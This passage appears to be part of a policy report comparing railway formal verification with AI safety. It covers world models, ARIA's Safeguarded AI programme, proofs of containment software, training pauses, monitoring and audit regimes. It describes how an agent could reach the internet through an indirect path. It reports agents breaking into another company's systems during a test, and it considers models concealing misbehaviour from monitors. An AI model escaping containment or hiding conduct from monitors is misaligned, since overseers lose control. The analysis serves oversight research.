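The most capable AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, have no fixed task, unlike an obstacle detector on a train. People ask them for advice and computer programs, and increasingly run them as agents, which use other software to carry out long tasks on their own. A developer could try to prove properties of the model's behaviour or of the ordinary software that controls what the model can reach. The railway's conditions fit that software much better than they fit the model's behaviour.

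### Closing the domain by describing it

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to make proof possible for AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

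Suppose an AI controls the outflow of a water tank that must never hold more than 100 cubic metres. According to the world model, up to 3 cubic metres flow in each hour, and the AI can release up to 5. If the tank holds *w* and the AI proposes to release *u*, the level an hour later is at most *w* + 3 − *u*. A small program called a gatekeeper allows the action only if *w* + 3 − *u* ≤ 100. At 99 cubic metres, the AI must release at least 2. A safe action exists even when the tank is full, because releasing 3 keeps the level at or below 100. The guarantee holds however the AI chooses *u*, so nobody has to understand its neural network.

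The guarantee fails if a storm brings in more than 3 cubic metres. If that happens in one hour in 10,000, the proof can only show that the chance of an overflow in a year of 8,760 hours is at most 88 per cent. To get that limit below 0.01 per cent, somebody would have to show that such an hour comes less than once in 10,000 years. The tank's model is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it is wrong in the hours when the tank could overflow. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes more generally that accurate predictions do not by themselves make a world model safe to rely on.

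Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that where possible it should err on the side of caution. But too much caution can make it impossible to prove that the system is safe. If the model allows for an inflow of 6 cubic metres every hour and the AI can release only 5, the level may keep rising, so no starting level is safe forever. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research proposal, suggests that agents learn world models whose errors can be measured, which would help to show how much caution is enough.

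The specification is harder to write for a general-purpose model. A tank's safety requirement can be written as a limit, but there is no formula for "never help anyone cause serious harm". The same explanation of how a lock works may help a locksmith or a burglar, so the world model would have to include the reader. Scania's engineers struggled to write exact requirements even for one steering module with a limited set of inputs. People agree on whether most pictures show a person on the track, but they often disagree about which answers a model should refuse to give.

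The main programme built on these ideas has moved away from proving what AI does. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. His successor, Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original plan was to show AI working under mathematical guarantees and so build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. She now considers timely international consensus on this less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building proof tools, and cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems.

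ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed proof. It had hoped that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, but says events have shown otherwise. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems as his leading candidate for a demonstration. Such a firewall would protect infrastructure from attackers who use AI, but verifying it would prove nothing about the AI itself. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and was still inviting proposals in autumn 2026, so most of its results are still to come.

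The technology prevents a closed domain for the general behaviour of these models. For grid planning or supply chains, supporters of the guaranteed safe approach can rightly argue that openness is a commercial choice, since a company could offer its model only for those tasks, behind a gatekeeper, and a law could require this. But such a law would rule out most current uses of the models, and ARIA's own experience suggests that few governments are ready to pass one.

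### Proving the fences instead

The software around a model is a much more promising target for formal methods, because permissions are yes-or-no values, as in an interlocking. Suppose an agent runs on a computer with no internet connection but can download programs from a shared store, and the store can fetch new programs from the internet. The agent then has an indirect path to the internet through the store. A tool that follows every permitted connection finds that path. If engineers change the store so that only staff can bring in new programs, the tool can prove that no path remains.

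That proof assumes that the diagram lists every connection. If a fault in the store's software lets the agent run its own commands there, the agent gains a connection that the diagram omits. Engineers can rule out such faults only by proving the software correct too, which has worked for small programs. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. In it, proven components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

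AI developers have a practical reason to want this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the restructuring that followed. OpenAI now isolates models in virtual machines, trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually try to break out. However, these attempts are only tests, and a containment system that passes them may still fail against a later attack.

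The closed-domain condition therefore holds for a small core of containment software. That core may be a tiny part of a system with millions of lines of unproven code that change every week, but Airbus faced a similar difficulty and still found it worthwhile to prove one function at a time. The more serious limit is that even perfect containment doesn't control what passes through the permitted channels. A model without internet access can still give dangerous advice to an authorised user who has it, and an agent that books flights or repairs software needs access to the outside world to be useful.

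### What cheaper proofs leave to pay for

AI can also write the proofs. It proposes a program with a proof, and a small, trusted checker rejects the proof if it is invalid, so nobody has to trust the AI. Dalrymple argues that this makes it harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary testing does, because the proof has to cover every case.

Proof took about 27 per cent of the work on the Roissy airport shuttle project. If AI had done all of the proof, people would still have had to do the other 73 per cent, including analysing the documents and building the models. AI can help with those tasks too, but a proof can succeed even when the specification leaves something out, as with the aircraft function that ignored a command of 10 degrees.

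Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people audit these. Making proofs easier to produce may not raise the proven share of the world's software, because AI also makes programming easier. If AI multiplied the amount of code by ten and the amount of proven code by five, the proven share would halve.

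### When stopping is enough

AI developers paused or delayed work on their models several times in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its coming model Astra. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, and later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

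A paused training run is in some ways a better safe state than a stopped train, because the half-trained model is simply stored as files, while a stopped train can leave passengers stuck in a tunnel. Pausing does cause delay, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls "a real competitive cost".

Stopping an AI system prevents harm only while the danger is still within the developer's systems. After OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, switching them off could end the attack but not undo it. A developer also cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or that it has published, or make a user forget instructions the model has already given.

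The speed of detection therefore matters. SACEM's controller checked for errors in every calculation cycle. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring flagging a concern. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour.

One of OpenAI's newer rules is closer to the railway's fail-safe principle. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A missing response therefore stops training, just as a loss of current turns a relay-controlled signal red. But the rule depends on the monitor raising an alert. Unlike a relay, which drops without any judgement when the current fails, the monitor has to detect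 misbehaviour, possibly by a model that conceals it.

Stopping the models may also become more dangerous as people come to depend on them. OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a suspect model and the models defending against it shared a fault, switching them all off would also remove that defence.

General-purpose AI has a safe state, in which stopping the system is enough to prevent harm, during training and tests inside a containment system that works. Policy could extend this to services that run on the developer's own computers by requiring that the developer be able to switch them off. The technology makes a safe state impossible for copies held by others and for harm already done. The Hugging Face attack is the best argument against counting on a safe state even during training and tests, because a developer that doesn't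 know its containment has failed also doesn't know that stopping is no longer enough. OpenAI concluded from the attack that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating models from other systems) alone.

Another objection is that a developer that stops may leave the field to a less careful one, whereas a stopped train does not make the other trains more dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a version of this argument when he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Congressman Greg Casar, by contrast, thinks slowing down is insufficient and has proposed with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They disagree about whether a general stop is possible and desirable, but both face the problem that a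 pause by one company would not stop its competitors.

### Few developers, short-lived models

This condition holds because few companies can build the most capable models. Six technology companies signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, and one of them, Nvidia, is mainly a chip maker. The main duties in a new Illinois law apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenues above $500 million (Cooley, 2026). These companies could easily afford proof tools. ARIA's entire programme costs about a thousandth of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public in November.

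The signalling cases suggest this will not matter much by itself, since Siemens and Ansaldo sold to the same Paris operator but only one of them built its software in B. Competition may also cancel the advantage. A signalling supplier that spends six more weeks on a proof usually keeps its contract. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. A few companies can agree on common rules more easily than many can, but each has more to gain by breaking the agreement.

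AI models don't stay in use for long. Developers replace them within months, and the pace is rising. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Developers would have to redo any proof about a network after retraining it. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek trade report, says Anthropic will try 14 days. Both periods are very short compared with the decades a braking program may stay in service.

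The parts around the models could last much longer. Researchers published the proof of the seL4 kernel in 2009, and engineers can still build on it. If a proof costs £3 million, that is £750,000 a month for a model that lasts four months, but £25,000 a month for a containment core that lasts ten years, or £100,000 for each of the 30 successive models it holds. The cost of proofs for chips, and for the interface through which an agent requests permission to act, could be spread in the same way.

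Such parts will last only if developers keep them stable, and so far they have not. OpenAI substantially rebuilt its containment within months of the July attack. Regulators or a standards body could encourage stability by fixing a common interface for agents' permissions, as RATP did when it specified Octys so that one supplier's equipment could replace another's. Policy could therefore make the parts around the models last, but the models themselves will not last as long as they improve this quickly.

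ARIA's programme implies instead that a system's long life will stop mattering once AI can redo a proof as fast as engineers change the software. The chip industry is evidence for this, because it proves designs correct even though it replaces them every few years. But the argument works only if the specification stays the same when the program changes, so the specification still needs a long life.

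### Nobody with RATP's powers

No buyer of AI can do all that RATP could for Line 14, which was to demand proof, help pay for the tools, inspect the code and approve the result. ARIA, like RATP, is paying for proof tools, and its £59 million is more than twenty times the cost of industrialising Atelier B. But it isn't a major customer of the model developers and cannot put conditions in their contracts. Most customers are companies and individuals who each account for a tiny share of sales.

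Governments could be demanding customers, because they buy AI and could require proof of the containment software in what they buy. Procurement rules could get in the way, as European rules later stopped RATP from insisting on B. Airbus adopted proof without any airline asking for it, but there proof replaced expensive tests that its assessors already required. AI developers have no comparable legal burden of testing for proof to replace, so somebody outside would have to create the demand.

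Assessors might do so. The arrangements made or proposed by the end of 2026 differ widely in what outsiders can see and stop.

| Arrangement | Force | What an outsider can examine | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Line 14 | Contract | Specifications, program and proofs | RATP |
| EU AI Act, enforced since August 2026 | Law | Documents and the model itself | European Commission, for the EU market |
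| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Law | Compliance with the Act and internal controls | Nobody, through the audit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Whether the company's safeguards work | The company |
| OpenAI's safety cases, September 2026 | Company policy | Evidence behind the safety case | Senior managers |

The European Commission comes closest to RATP. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, whereas RATP could refuse a system before it carried passengers. The Act also requires developers to assess and reduce risks, but not to prove anything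 mathematically.

Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and will assess the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the state's AI safety law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must hand over unredacted versions of what it publishes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. California and New York, the other two states with such laws, do not require an audit.

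The audit is strict, but the obligation it checks is fairly weak. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which largely means following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. If models last four months, a developer could also release three between one annual audit and the next. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

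The White House accord is less demanding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord does not name a common auditor or set a testing method. Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He wants mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, with the power to block a model, and outside evaluators who have the same access as employees. That would give AI something like RATP's laboratory, but at the end of November it was one executive's proposal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had already committed OpenAI to supporting mandatory national rules.

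OpenAI borrowed its idea of a safety case directly from industries such as railways. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documents covering the model's training, containment and monitoring before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Another member of the team would write a dissenting report, and senior managers would review the case, each with a veto. In September OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but by November it reported that it had introduced them.

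The dissenting report is a good idea that a railway could copy. The veto is a real power, but the managers who hold it work for the company that loses money if they use it. A signalling supplier's safety case, by contrast, goes to an assessor independent of the developers. OpenAI's plan lets auditors check the case but, as reported, doesn't give them a veto.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering a system only "in a given context". A metro line is such a context, and so is a training run in an isolated computer cluster, which makes OpenAI's starting point sensible. A model that millions of people can use for anything has no single context, so its safety case has the same difficulty as the world model of a guaranteed safe AI.

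Assessors also need something to measure. A railway function's SIL depends on how bad its failure would be. OpenAI instead proposes thresholds based on capability, which it would measure mainly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If the model gave the actual next words probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub>, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × … × *p*<sub>n</sub>)<sup>−1/*n*</sup>. For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, that is √16, or 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

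InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. An assessor would have little to do if only the developer could measure the threshold.

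Policy can create assessors who expect proof, and Europe and Illinois have already taken some of the steps. The most serious objection is that legislators can require an audit but cannot supply the knowledge to carry it out. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reports that according to an industry association, the Illinois audits do not yet have a standard method, a qualified profession or agreed rules of evidence. The association's members would have to pay for the audits, but the railway's history supports its point. RATP's engineers had used proof to check SACEM before any European standard recommended the technique, so the standard could describe something that people had seen work. Assessors have no such technique to ask for when they judge the behaviour of a general-purpose model. They do have one for the containment software, and could reasonably start by asking for a proof that the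 agent has no path to the internet.
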